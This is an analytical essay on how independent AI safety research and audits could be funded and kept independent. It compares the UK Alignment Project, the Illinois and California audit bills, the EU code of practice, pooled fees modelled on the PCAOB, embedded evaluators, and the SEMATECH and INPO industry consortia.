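The developer's contribution could pay for itself if it brought in enough money from other backers. Each pound spent on projects returns about 44p to the developer, so each pound it gives would have to bring in at least £1.25 from others. AISI could have created such a link by holding back some public money until companies matched it, but the announcements mention no such condition.

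A company may still give for other benefits, which in this example must be worth at least £3.2 million to it. Britain's deputy prime minister announced OpenAI's contribution at an international summit, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI also gains contact with researchers it may want to hire and the goodwill of an institute that tests its models.

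### Who can steer the research

Although the fund is described as a pool, UK AISI says that each funder may score full proposals by its own criteria and set its own terms. A cloud company could therefore favour projects that need a lot of computing, and a developer could favour those that suit its own models. OpenAI says it joined after the vetting, which would have given it little opportunity to do this, but AWS and Anthropic were members from the start. AISI could show whether any funder favoured such projects by publishing which funder paid for each one.

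Companies also have links to the advisory board. Zico Kolter, one of the advisers, is on OpenAI's board, and another, Sydney Levine, is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* argued when the project launched that relying so heavily on corporate partners raised questions about independence.

I think the choice of subject matters more than any single grant. Both of AISI's research questions concern problems that developers need to solve to sell more capable products, and neither would lead a researcher to investigate whether a developer had kept its safety promises. Within those limits, the selection does not look timid, since it includes LawZero, which is trying to build a different kind of AI from the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. LawZero's success could embarrass both companies.

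The money gives companies little direct leverage over AISI because it goes to outside researchers, not AISI's staff. If the Alignment Project's £27 million is spent over two years, each year's spending equals about a fifth of AISI's £66 million core budget. AISI could still test models if every company withdrew from the fund.

### One fund or many

The Alignment Project opened with the equivalent of $20 million, which was large for its field. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work, had made about $12 million of technical alignment grants in 2024. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder. ARIA, one of the Alignment Project's backers, was already spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a separate British programme.

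A shared fund lets researchers reach 16 backers with one application and lets a small donor rely on reviewers it could not afford to hire. AISI can also spread the money across subjects that a company would probably overlook, such as economics and cognitive science.

Separate company schemes tend to stay closer to the company's products. In August 2026, for example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. The company suggested topics but allowed others. Such a scheme is quick to set up and may pay for good work, but only for work that Tinker can support.

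The Alignment Project cannot make developers open their models to the researchers it funds. OpenAI itself says that outsiders often struggle to do research that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing. A researcher who needs to look inside a model has to use an open-weight one or persuade a company to help. Developers also don't have to adopt what the researchers find. If LawZero's design turned out to be safer but slower, its competitors could ignore it.

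State backing has not made the fund permanent either. In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer. By August UK AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, but some of those who ran the first round had found other work. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and other researchers from its alignment team had helped found Resolution, a non-profit that does alignment research itself.

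In July, Resolution received a grant of up to $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, more than four times the value of the whole Alignment Project. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is firm and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution will pass a small part of the money to other researchers, so a charity with a single funder will now do some of the grantmaking that AISI had planned to continue.

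## Mandatory audits and pooled fees: making developers pay

Developers give money to the Alignment Project voluntarily and can stop. A law can make them pay, either by requiring each developer to hire an auditor for its own models or by charging every developer a fee and letting an independent body spend the money. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits. Nobody has yet set up a compulsory fund for AI, but listed American companies have paid for the supervision of accountants through compulsory fees for more than twenty years.

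### The Illinois audit law

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that much of it follows earlier laws in California and New York, which make frontier developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Unlike those laws, SB 315 requires an independent audit. This requirement covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

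Each of these developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the auditor's job as checking whether the developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls keep it compliant. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the act also requires developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The framework must cover cybersecurity, internal governance and the developer's own use of its models.

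Suppose a developer promises in its framework that no employee will use a new model until specialists have tested whether it could help someone with biological weapons. The auditor could ask for the test records and compare their dates with the date of first internal use. This would show whether the developer broke its promise, but not necessarily whether the promise was too weak, so a developer with modest commitments could pass more easily than one with ambitious ones.

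The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier safety and that neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The financial-interest rule stops an auditor from owning shares in its client, but it presumably doesn't cover the audit fee, since otherwise nobody could do the work. An auditor with two clients paying $5 million each would lose half its income if one left. The public sees only a "high-level summary", which the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the report.

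Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and the penalties are small for companies of this size, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If an audit cost $5 million, a developer might save money by skipping it and paying a single fine, though it would have to explain this to customers. The six companies that signed the White House Accord have already promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, so the Illinois audit may add little to their costs.

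### California's bills and the European code

California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, offered developers some protection against lawsuits over injury or property damage if they voluntarily had their AI models certified. The state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify models, after checking, among other things, that they were independent of the industry. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a body that lost its independence. Developers would choose which approved body to use and pay it for certification.

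Competition between certifiers might lower prices and improve methods, but it could also reward the most lenient ones. American banking has had this problem even with public supervisors. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised, and those lenders could switch to a different supervisor by changing their legal form. Washington Mutual alone supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's income. In 2008 Washington Mutual collapsed in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the agency two years later.

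Another California bill, AB 1405, would regulate the auditors. Anyone who conducts an AI audit required by state law would have to register with a state agency, which would also take complaints about misconduct. The bill would restrict auditors from taking jobs with companies they had recently audited. Companies would choose and pay their own auditors, so the bill would work best alongside a law such as Illinois's. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California wanted mandatory audits but that lawmakers were still learning about auditors' work.

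The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to add testing by qualified outside evaluators to their own. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and publicly for a qualified evaluator and found none. A shortage of evaluators therefore weakens the code.

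Under the code, the developer picks the evaluator and would normally pay, but the evaluator should not depend on the developer for money or management. As written, this goes further than Illinois's ban on financial interests, but the developer first judges whether an evaluator qualifies. Signatories also agree to give some outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, so a university or non-profit can examine it without taking the developer's money.

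The Commission buys some expertise directly. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with enforcing the AI Act. Five of the six contracts each cover one type of risk: biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, manipulation, and wider harm to society. The sixth is for software to test AI agents. Spread over three years, the total is about €3 million a year, or roughly 4% of the UK AI Security Institute's annual budget.

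| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor or tester | Who pays | Main protection for independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Neither may have a financial interest in the other |
| California SB 813, as first proposed | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The state can withdraw approval |
| California AB 1405, as proposed | The audited company | The audited company | Registration, and limits on changing sides |
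| EU code of practice | The developer | Normally the developer | No dependence on the developer for money or management |
| European Commission contracts | The Commission | EU taxpayers | The developer has no say |

### When the audited company pays

Auditors of company accounts have long worked under the first arrangement, sometimes with terrible results. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from consulting and other services in 2000, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron.

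Enron shows how badly such an arrangement can fail, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives a better idea of how often it does. Heavily polluting factories there must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 factories. In that group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and sent people to repeat some of the measurements.

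Auditors under the old rules often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely in this way, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the common pool. AI audits are also harder to repeat than measurements of chimney smoke, because they require access to the same model and agreement on what to measure. Even so, the experiment is direct evidence that auditors report more honestly when the companies they check do not hire and pay them.

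### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie, fellows at the Future of Life Institute and the French non-profit SaferAI, propose a similar pool for AI, called the AI Assessment Fund. Frontier developers would pay in, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run it, taking advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum standards for assessors, such as good internal security and experience in attacking models to find weaknesses. Assessors who worked with a single developer would have to rotate after a set period, and they could report attempts to interfere through a protected channel.

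One proposal is that each company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Its July 2025 estimate put the leading companies' spending at $19 billion to $100 billion each, which gives contributions of about $10 million to $50 million each. The fund would grow with the industry. But capital spending is a poor measure of who develops the models. A company that builds its own data centres would pay much more than a rival that rents the same computers, because rent does not count as capital spending.

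The proposal also relies on companies to contribute voluntarily, with the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) providing the first money. It cites the independent management of the FMF's AI Safety Fund as a precedent, but the forum has run that fund itself since its outside manager closed. Companies would be tempted to leave the cost of a voluntary fund to others, and the people running it might be too lenient with its largest contributor.

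Accounting faced a version of this problem before Enron collapsed. In 2001 the company considered giving $500,000 over five years to the body responsible for international accounting standards. In an email later released by a Senate committee, an Andersen partner wrote that an Enron executive wanted to know whether the money would bring access to the people in charge.

The closest working model for a compulsory fund is the fee that listed companies pay to finance the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 in response to Enron and similar scandals. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can fine those firms or ban them from the work. The companies still choose their own auditors and pay them separately from the fee.

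Each company's payment depends on its market value:

Company's fee = total fee × (company's average monthly market value ÷ combined average for all paying companies)

Suppose the board needs $350 million from companies whose combined value is $70 trillion. A company worth $3.5 trillion has 5% of the total value and pays $17.5 million. One worth $700 million pays $3,500, and most companies worth less than $75 million pay nothing. Brokers pay under a separate formula. An auditor may not approve the accounts of a company whose fee is overdue, so a company that refuses to pay could lose its stock market listing.

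The PCAOB's budget for 2025 was about $400 million, almost all of it from these fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the budget each year, so the board, unlike the American AI testing centre, does not need Congress to fund it. But Congress could still abolish the board, and in 2025 the House of Representatives voted to do so and give its work to the commission. The board survived because the Senate dropped the measure.

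Confidential information also leaked from the board, despite its independent income. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from former board staff it had hired. KPMG could then review those audits before the inspectors arrived, much as a developer could train a model on leaked test questions. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI fund would need to restrict which jobs its staff could take after leaving, however it raised its money.

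AI revenue is probably the best available basis for a fee on AI developers, although a company that sells many products could argue about how much of its revenue comes from AI. Market value would be awkward because Google's value, for example, includes its search business, and a private company has no market price. Profit would be worse because many AI developers lose money. The EU already has this problem with the supervision fee it charges the largest online platforms. It caps the fee at 0.05% of worldwide profit, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing.

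The formula strongly affects how much each developer pays. Take a hypothetical fund of $100 million a year, with four contributors whose revenues are $50 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion. If they split the cost equally, the smallest developer would pay ten times as large a share of its revenue as the largest. If they paid in proportion to revenue, each would pay 0.1%. Under the formula in the last column, each company's first $5 billion of revenue is exempt and it pays 0.125% of the rest.

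| Revenue | Equal split | In proportion to revenue | In proportion to revenue above $5bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50bn | $25m (0.05%) | $50m (0.1%) | $56.25m (0.11%) |
| $30bn | $25m (0.08%) | $30m (0.1%) | $31.25m (0.10%) |
| $15bn | $25m (0.17%) | $15m (0.1%) | $12.5m (0.08%) |
| $5bn | $25m (0.5%) | $5m (0.1%) | Nothing |

If contributions were voluntary, the largest developer could halve the fund's budget by leaving. That power over a body that is supposed to assess it is the strongest reason to make the fee compulsory. A single fund would also be the assessors' only customer, so an assessor that fell out with it might have to close, whereas one that loses a developer's contract can look for another developer. The people who run the fund therefore must not answer to the developers.

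Apart from any gain in independence, the fund could pay for one set of methods and use it on every model, whereas five separate auditors would each build their own tests. It could also require assessors to publish whatever would not help an attacker.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of favouring large firms

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for federal legislation on 30 November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reports that developers would have to assess the risks each time they started developing a model or tried to deploy one internally. A federal agency or a government-licensed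 private organisation would check their work. Testers would also stage cyberattacks on a developer to find out whether thieves could steal its models.

The government could block a model that was too capable for its safeguards. Pankit Desai, head of the cybersecurity company Sequretek, objected in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that nobody could enforce this until good measures of capability existed. Developing those measures is shared work that a common fund could pay for.

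David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, thinks such rules would help large companies at the expense of small ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he responded to the essay by objecting to a proposal to cover models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Leading models take about 100 times as many, so he expects the rules to reach developers far behind the frontier, which would find the costs harder to bear.

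He is right about fixed costs, which would burden small companies here just as they would under the planned Standards Authority. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 5% from one that earns $100 million.

Exempting smaller developers removes the most extreme cases. Illinois does not require audits from developers with revenue of $500 million or less, so a $5 million audit would take at most about 1% of a covered company's revenue. That is still 100 times the share the $50 billion company would pay. The exemption also creates a sudden jump in costs, because a company at the threshold that earns one more dollar would have to pay $5 million for an audit.

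Anthropic's own plan from June 2026 also exempted some developers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover only developers that passed the 10²⁵ threshold and either earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a research budget below $1 billion would owe nothing, however large its model. In October Sacks warned that a bill he said Anthropic had written would reach beyond Big Tech. His warning is much stronger if that bill dropped the revenue and spending tests. He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

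Scaling fees to revenue would address the rest of his point about money. At 0.1%, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $500,000 instead of $5 million. The $50 billion company would pay $50 million, ten times the cost of hiring its own auditor. Large developers might well oppose such a fee, which suggests it would not favour them.

A better formula would not reduce the time a small company's engineers spend preparing for an audit, stop large companies from influencing what the auditors test, or address Sacks's complaint about delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called a proposed testing body a "DMV for AI" in August, after the offices where American drivers wait for their licences. He also said that American drug and aircraft regulators take years to approve a product.

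Fees can shorten a queue if they pay for more examiners. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies for reviewing new medicines, and its review times roughly halved over the next decade. But a regulator that needs those payments may become too eager to please the companies. That risk is smaller if developers owe the fee whether or not they have a model waiting for approval.

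Sacks would rather rely on product liability, the law that lets people sue over defective products. Strict liability for software takes effect in the EU on 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability costs careful companies little, and small ones do not need to pay an auditor. But it works badly for disasters, because a developer whose model helped start an epidemic could not pay for all the damage, and the victims might never learn which model was involved.

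Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him arguing that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. California's SB 813 would have offered developers nearly the opposite. Amodei's version is safer for the public because a certificate from a lenient auditor would not prevent victims from seeking compensation.

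### Evaluators inside the companies

An annual audit mostly covers what a company has already done. In September, Amodei (2026) suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should also let outside evaluators work inside them permanently, with access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, OpenAI followed, and by the end of November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

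An embedded evaluator could learn things that a tester with only the finished model would miss. She might see that engineers had ignored a warning during training, or that the company had rerun a failed safety test until the model passed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which the evaluators then try to confirm or disprove and report on publicly. Apollo warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

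Evaluators' access is already a problem. According to thezvi, the companies are doing useful things but have not let evaluators see everything an employee could, partly to protect trade secrets. That concern is legitimate, particularly if the evaluator also works at a rival, but it also gives a company an easy excuse to withhold something embarrassing. Because the pledges are voluntary, an evaluator who disagrees with the company about access can only complain or leave.

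Amodei compares placing evaluators inside AI companies to bank supervision, and says the evaluators could come from the government or from licensed private bodies. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has supervisors working inside the largest national banks, and it charges all the banks it supervises fees based on their assets. A bank therefore pays for its supervisors but cannot replace them with friendlier ones. Nuclear plants also pay fees to their regulator. The AI pledges so far provide for evaluators inside the company, but without the legal power that bank supervisors have.

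### How evaluators pay their bills

METR, the evaluator that Amodei named as an example in September, relies mostly on donations. In 2024 it announced $17 million from donors through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. It has not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and usage credits. If METR publishes a mild report, readers need not wonder whether it hoped for another contract. It can also refuse a job on bad terms without laying off staff.

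Evaluators that refuse fees can still face doubts about their independence, as METR did when Sacks questioned its independence in September. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. A company that gives evaluators free access can also withdraw it. Donors may have a financial interest in AI companies too. Jaan Tallinn, who helped finance the AI Safety Fund, was an early investor in Anthropic. Koivula and Tlaie add that evaluators who came from AI companies may still own shares they cannot yet sell. Evaluators could at least disclose such links in each report.

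Other testers, including SecureBio and Irregular, earn money from the industry. Apollo also offers a monitoring product, so a developer could be both its customer and the subject of its evaluations. Income from customers lets a tester grow without persuading a foundation to fund it every few years, and developers are more likely to use a test they have paid for. This income is less worrying when it comes from many customers and no single one can shut the tester down, but that is hard to arrange with so few frontier developers.

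Donors would also struggle to fund the work that developers have now promised to allow. If five developers each hosted ten evaluators, at $400,000 per evaluator, this would cost $20 million a year, more than METR's whole award from the Audacious Project. Developers could easily afford this, but an evaluator paid by her host company would be uncomfortably close to an ordinary employee. The hypothetical $100 million fund could pay for all fifty evaluators with a fifth of its money.

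## SEMATECH: what happened when the state paid half of a research consortium

Nobody yet knows whether AI companies would spend less of their own money on shared safety work if the state paid for part of it, because no mixed scheme for AI has run long enough. Some of the best evidence from another industry comes from American computer chip makers. In August 1987 a group of them, which soon had 14 members, founded a research consortium called SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology". Until the mid-1990s, the federal government paid about half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year.

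Japan overtook the United States as the leading chip producer in 1985, and the Defense Department worried that American weapons would come to depend on foreign chips. In December 1987 Congress authorised the department to match member companies' contributions to SEMATECH. The government expected to pay $100 million a year for five years, and DARPA, the department's research agency, oversaw the money. The members, which had to be American-owned, included Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, and all the members together had about 80% of the country's chipmaking capacity.

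### Machines, not designs

SEMATECH did not design chips, and its by-laws barred it from selling them. Members competed on their designs, so sharing those would have meant giving away what they sold. They had less to lose by discussing how to run a factory, because they bought machines from the same suppliers and struggled with similar faults. *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, says members often discovered that they had been guarding similar trade secrets.

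Silicon Valley Group, an equipment maker, benefited from this cooperation. Several chip makers had asked it for custom changes to one machine, and it was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once. A SEMATECH team ranked the requests and made the first ten subsystems the standard version, which cut nine months from the work, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992).

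SEMATECH planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house, mainly on a factory in Austin, Texas, where staff would practise making chips with ever finer circuit lines. Members lent it more than half of its technical staff, typically for two years. In 1989 an internal study found that members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH then moved money from work on manufacturing methods to those suppliers. By 1991 about 48% of its budget went to outside research, mostly through contracts with the suppliers.

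### Dues with a floor and a ceiling

Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). Small companies therefore paid a larger share of their chip sales than the largest companies did.

| Yearly chip sales | Dues | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $20m | $1m | 5% |
| $100m | $1m | 1% |
| $1.5bn | $15m | 1% |
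| $6bn | $15m | 0.25% |

Every member had one vote on the board, and SEMATECH defended its dues as a way to stop large members from dominating. A company that joined late owed back dues for every year since the start, so companies could not save money by waiting to see whether the consortium succeeded. The board agreed in principle to drop this rule after 1992, but GAO noted that no serious applicant had come forward to test that decision.

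By the end of 1991, members had paid $393 million and DARPA $370 million. Taxpayers' actual share was slightly higher, because five members had charged other federal contracts for some of their dues or some of the pay of staff they lent to the consortium.

The federal money was a matching grant, but it was capped at $100 million, so members had little reason to pay more than their dues.

### Leaving and staying out

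Members could leave with two years' notice. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained about the new direction, which they saw as handing cash to equipment makers. LSI and Harris had joined for help cutting costs and raising yields (the share of chips on each wafer that work). They told GAO they had not received the returns they expected. Six other members said they were at least breaking even. Intel believed better production had saved it $200 million to $300 million, well above what it had paid in.

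GAO also interviewed executives at ten chip makers that had never joined SEMATECH. Most said their companies were too small to afford the $1 million minimum. The companies had generally benefited slightly or not at all, though half of the executives thought SEMATECH was making the American industry noticeably more competitive.

At first SEMATECH tried to prevent free-riding by keeping its results for members. A supplier that developed a machine with its help could not sell the machine to non-members for a year, and only members could license SEMATECH's own knowledge for the first two years. But the suppliers needed customers everywhere to compete with Japanese rivals, so SEMATECH dropped the sales ban in 1991. Members kept the right to receive new machines first, but usually after six to nine months anyone could buy them, including Japanese chip makers.

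Companies outside SEMATECH may have gained more from it than they realised. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) describes a doctoral thesis by John Horrigan on how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical progress. Horrigan found some evidence that non-members benefited. Among members, the clear gains went to companies, such as IBM, that made chips and also built computers or other systems from them.

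### A fall of $300 million a year

Irwin and Klenow studied whether SEMATECH led its members to spend more or less on research. They used the 1970 to 1993 accounts of 71 American firms classed as chip makers, which gave them 689 yearly observations. The data included only six of the 14 members, because the method was limited to firms whose main business was chips.

Members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards. Other firms' spending rose much faster, from 7.4% to 11.3%, but that may have been because new firms that spent heavily on research had entered the industry. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each firm with its own past, adjusting for its age, its research spending the year before, and industry-wide changes in each year. After these adjustments, membership appeared to lower a firm's research spending, including its SEMATECH dues, by 1.0 to 1.8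 percentage points of sales.

To convert this into dollars, they assumed a fall of 1.4 percentage points. In 1991 the members in the data had sales of $20.7 billion and spent $2.2 billion, or 10.6%, on research. Without SEMATECH these members would have spent 12%, or about $2.5 billion, so the fall was about $300 million a year.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *Sematech*, explain that sharing removed duplicate work. If one joint test can replace separate tests of the same machine by 14 firms, 13 tests can be dropped with no loss of knowledge. They argue that firms have every reason to arrange such savings themselves, so the savings do not justify a subsidy. They accept that public support may be justified because some of what one chip maker learns in production reaches others. But if the subsidy had mainly paid for extra research whose results reach other firms, members' spending should have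 risen.

A less favorable explanation is crowding out, in which public money replaces private spending. Simple dollar-for-dollar replacement can't account for the whole estimate, because the government paid only about $100 million a year.

Both explanations could be right at once. Members paid about $100 million in dues, so if their total spending fell by $300 million, their research spending outside the consortium fell by $400 million. SEMATECH spent $200 million, so each of its dollars replaced about two dollars of separate research. At that rate, a consortium funded only by the members' $100 million would have replaced $200 million of research and saved them $100 million. The other $200 million of savings came from the government's half. This estimate is rough because the $300 million covers only six members, while the dues came from all 14. Still, a public dollar can replace several private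 dollars when members share the results.

SEMATECH removed waste if members cancelled research that overlapped with other members' work, but some knowledge was lost if they cancelled research that nobody else was doing. Project records would help to show how much was lost, but Irwin and Klenow had only company totals. They looked for an effect on productivity, but the figures were too volatile to show one. Members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percentage points of sales relative to other firms, far more than a 1.4-point saving on research could explain. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 members directly, and five answered. Three said their total research spending had not changed, and two said SEMATECH had let them spend less.

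The comparison has other weaknesses. Firms chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that the adjustments missed. The method also measures members only against non-members, so if SEMATECH pushed non-members to spend more to keep up, members would appear to have cut their spending even if they had not.

### A second look at the numbers

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. They found that the published table had swapped the figures for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. Their estimate of one fall was 0.01 points, compared with the published 1.04, though a version that gave more weight to larger firms still showed a fall of 1.53. Many of the 71 firms were also poor comparisons. Only 11 made a broad range of chips, as all six members did, and 12 were not directly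 involved in making chips.

With only the broad chip makers, the estimated fall ranged from about 0.2 to 1.4 points, and none of the estimates was statistically significant. When larger firms were given more weight, adding more specialised chip makers made the estimated fall significant again, at about 1.5 points. Flamm and Wang then added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998, but the estimates became even less precise. They concluded that SEMATECH seems to have reduced members' research spending somewhat. I would treat the $300 million as a plausible size for the effect, not a measurement.

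They also dispute that sharing must reduce research spending, because joint work can make other projects worthwhile. Suppose two firms each need the same $60 million of preliminary research, plus a $50 million project of their own, to earn $100 million. Each would lose $10 million alone, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $80 million and gains $20 million, and total research spending rises from nothing to $160 million. There may still be a case for subsidy when firms share research, since an inventor may capture only part of an invention's value even if nobody copies it.

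Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, studied individual projects instead of company accounts. They calculated members' internal rate of return on a sample of projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993. This is the yearly interest rate at which the money spent would grow to equal the benefits, so a firm that spends $10 million and gets back $12 million a year later has earned 20%.

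Members had never tracked these benefits consistently, so their figures were partly guesswork. When a company could not put a number on a benefit, the study counted it as zero, which probably understated returns. The study did not estimate what the public gained or how members changed their own research. Even a very high return to members would therefore be a weak argument for the subsidy, because companies have good reason to pay for profitable projects themselves.

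### When the federal money ended

In 1992 DARPA proposed to cut its contribution to $80 million. GAO asked members whether they would make up the difference, and 10 of the 12 remaining members indicated they would not. Texas Instruments and AT&T said the money would have to come out of their other research or product development. Congress renewed the funding in 1993, but a year later SEMATECH announced that it would operate without federal money. Flamm and Wang report that federal funding ended in fiscal 1996 and that members then paid more than they had while the subsidy lasted.

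Members had an incentive to sound reluctant in 1992, because GAO was collecting their answers for the Senate subcommittee that handled the defence budget. Their later payments are better evidence of what they thought SEMATECH was worth. But the payments do not show that members replaced the whole federal share, or that SEMATECH could have started without it. DARPA considered public money critical in 1987, when many experts doubted that rival chip makers could cooperate, whereas by 1996 members could judge SEMATECH from nine years of experience.

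SEMATECH also began to work with foreign companies, and by 1999 it had restructured as International SEMATECH. It soon had eight American and five foreign members. Admitting foreign companies brought in new contributors, but it would have been hard to reconcile with a subsidy meant to help American firms catch up with foreign ones.

American chip makers did recover. VLSI Research, a market research firm, estimated that their average yield rose from 60% in 1986 to 84% in 1991, while Japan's rose from 75% to 93%. But the dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand had shifted from memory chips to microprocessors. Nobody has managed to separate SEMATECH's contribution from these other causes.

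### How much applies to AI safety

SEMATECH's 14 members together paid about $100 million a year, while the six members of the Frontier Model Forum paid at most $3 million in 2025. One likely reason is that SEMATECH's work raised its members' profits, since a factory earns more when it wastes fewer chips. A virology test doesn't make a chatbot cheaper to run. After a subsidy ended, AI companies might keep paying for software that saves their engineers time, or for warnings that protect their products. SEMATECH gives much less reason to expect them to keep paying for tests that mostly benefit the public.

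The dues are easier to copy, preferably without the high minimum. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership that would give access to part of the programme. Back dues discourage companies from waiting but make joining more expensive each year, which is a drawback if the aim is for every developer to take part. Early access to results is a reasonable reward for members when the result is a machine, but less so when it is a warning about a dangerous flaw.

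A subsidy for AI safety can succeed even if private spending falls, because some of that spending may be duplicated. Five developers lose nothing if they stop writing the same testing software separately, but if they stop testing the same model independently, they may lose the one test that would have found the fault. To tell which kind of work has been cut, a government that pays half should record what each company spends, and on what, before the first grant. It should also decide in advance when to stop paying, which GAO criticised the US government for not doing with SEMATECH.

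GAO also concluded that companies should lead such a consortium because they know their own needs best. That made sense for SEMATECH, which mostly tested equipment its members were considering buying. A bad result embarrassed a supplier and saved the members money, and no member had to publish findings against its own products. In AI safety testing, the companies leading the consortium would often have an interest in hiding bad results about their own products.

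## Nuclear power, chemicals and cars: industry safety bodies with and without a regulator

Unlike SEMATECH, the bodies that American nuclear operators and chemical makers have set up are meant to improve their members' safety. The nuclear body inspects its members, and a federal regulator can close a plant that ignores it. For more than ten years the chemical body had neither inspectors nor effective penalties, and its members cut their pollution more slowly than other firms did. In the car industry, the insurers who pay for injuries finance some of the most influential crash tests.

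### Inspections by other operators

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The same type of valve had stuck at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, 18 months earlier. Staff there had recovered in time, but the lesson never reached Three Mile Island. The accident also hurt electricity companies that had nothing to do with it, because investors sold shares in them too.

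The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Its first chairman said that each operator had become "a hostage of each other licensee", according to Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. Every company that runs an American nuclear plant belongs to INPO and pays it dues. By 2010, INPO was spending roughly $100 million a year, more than 30 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025.

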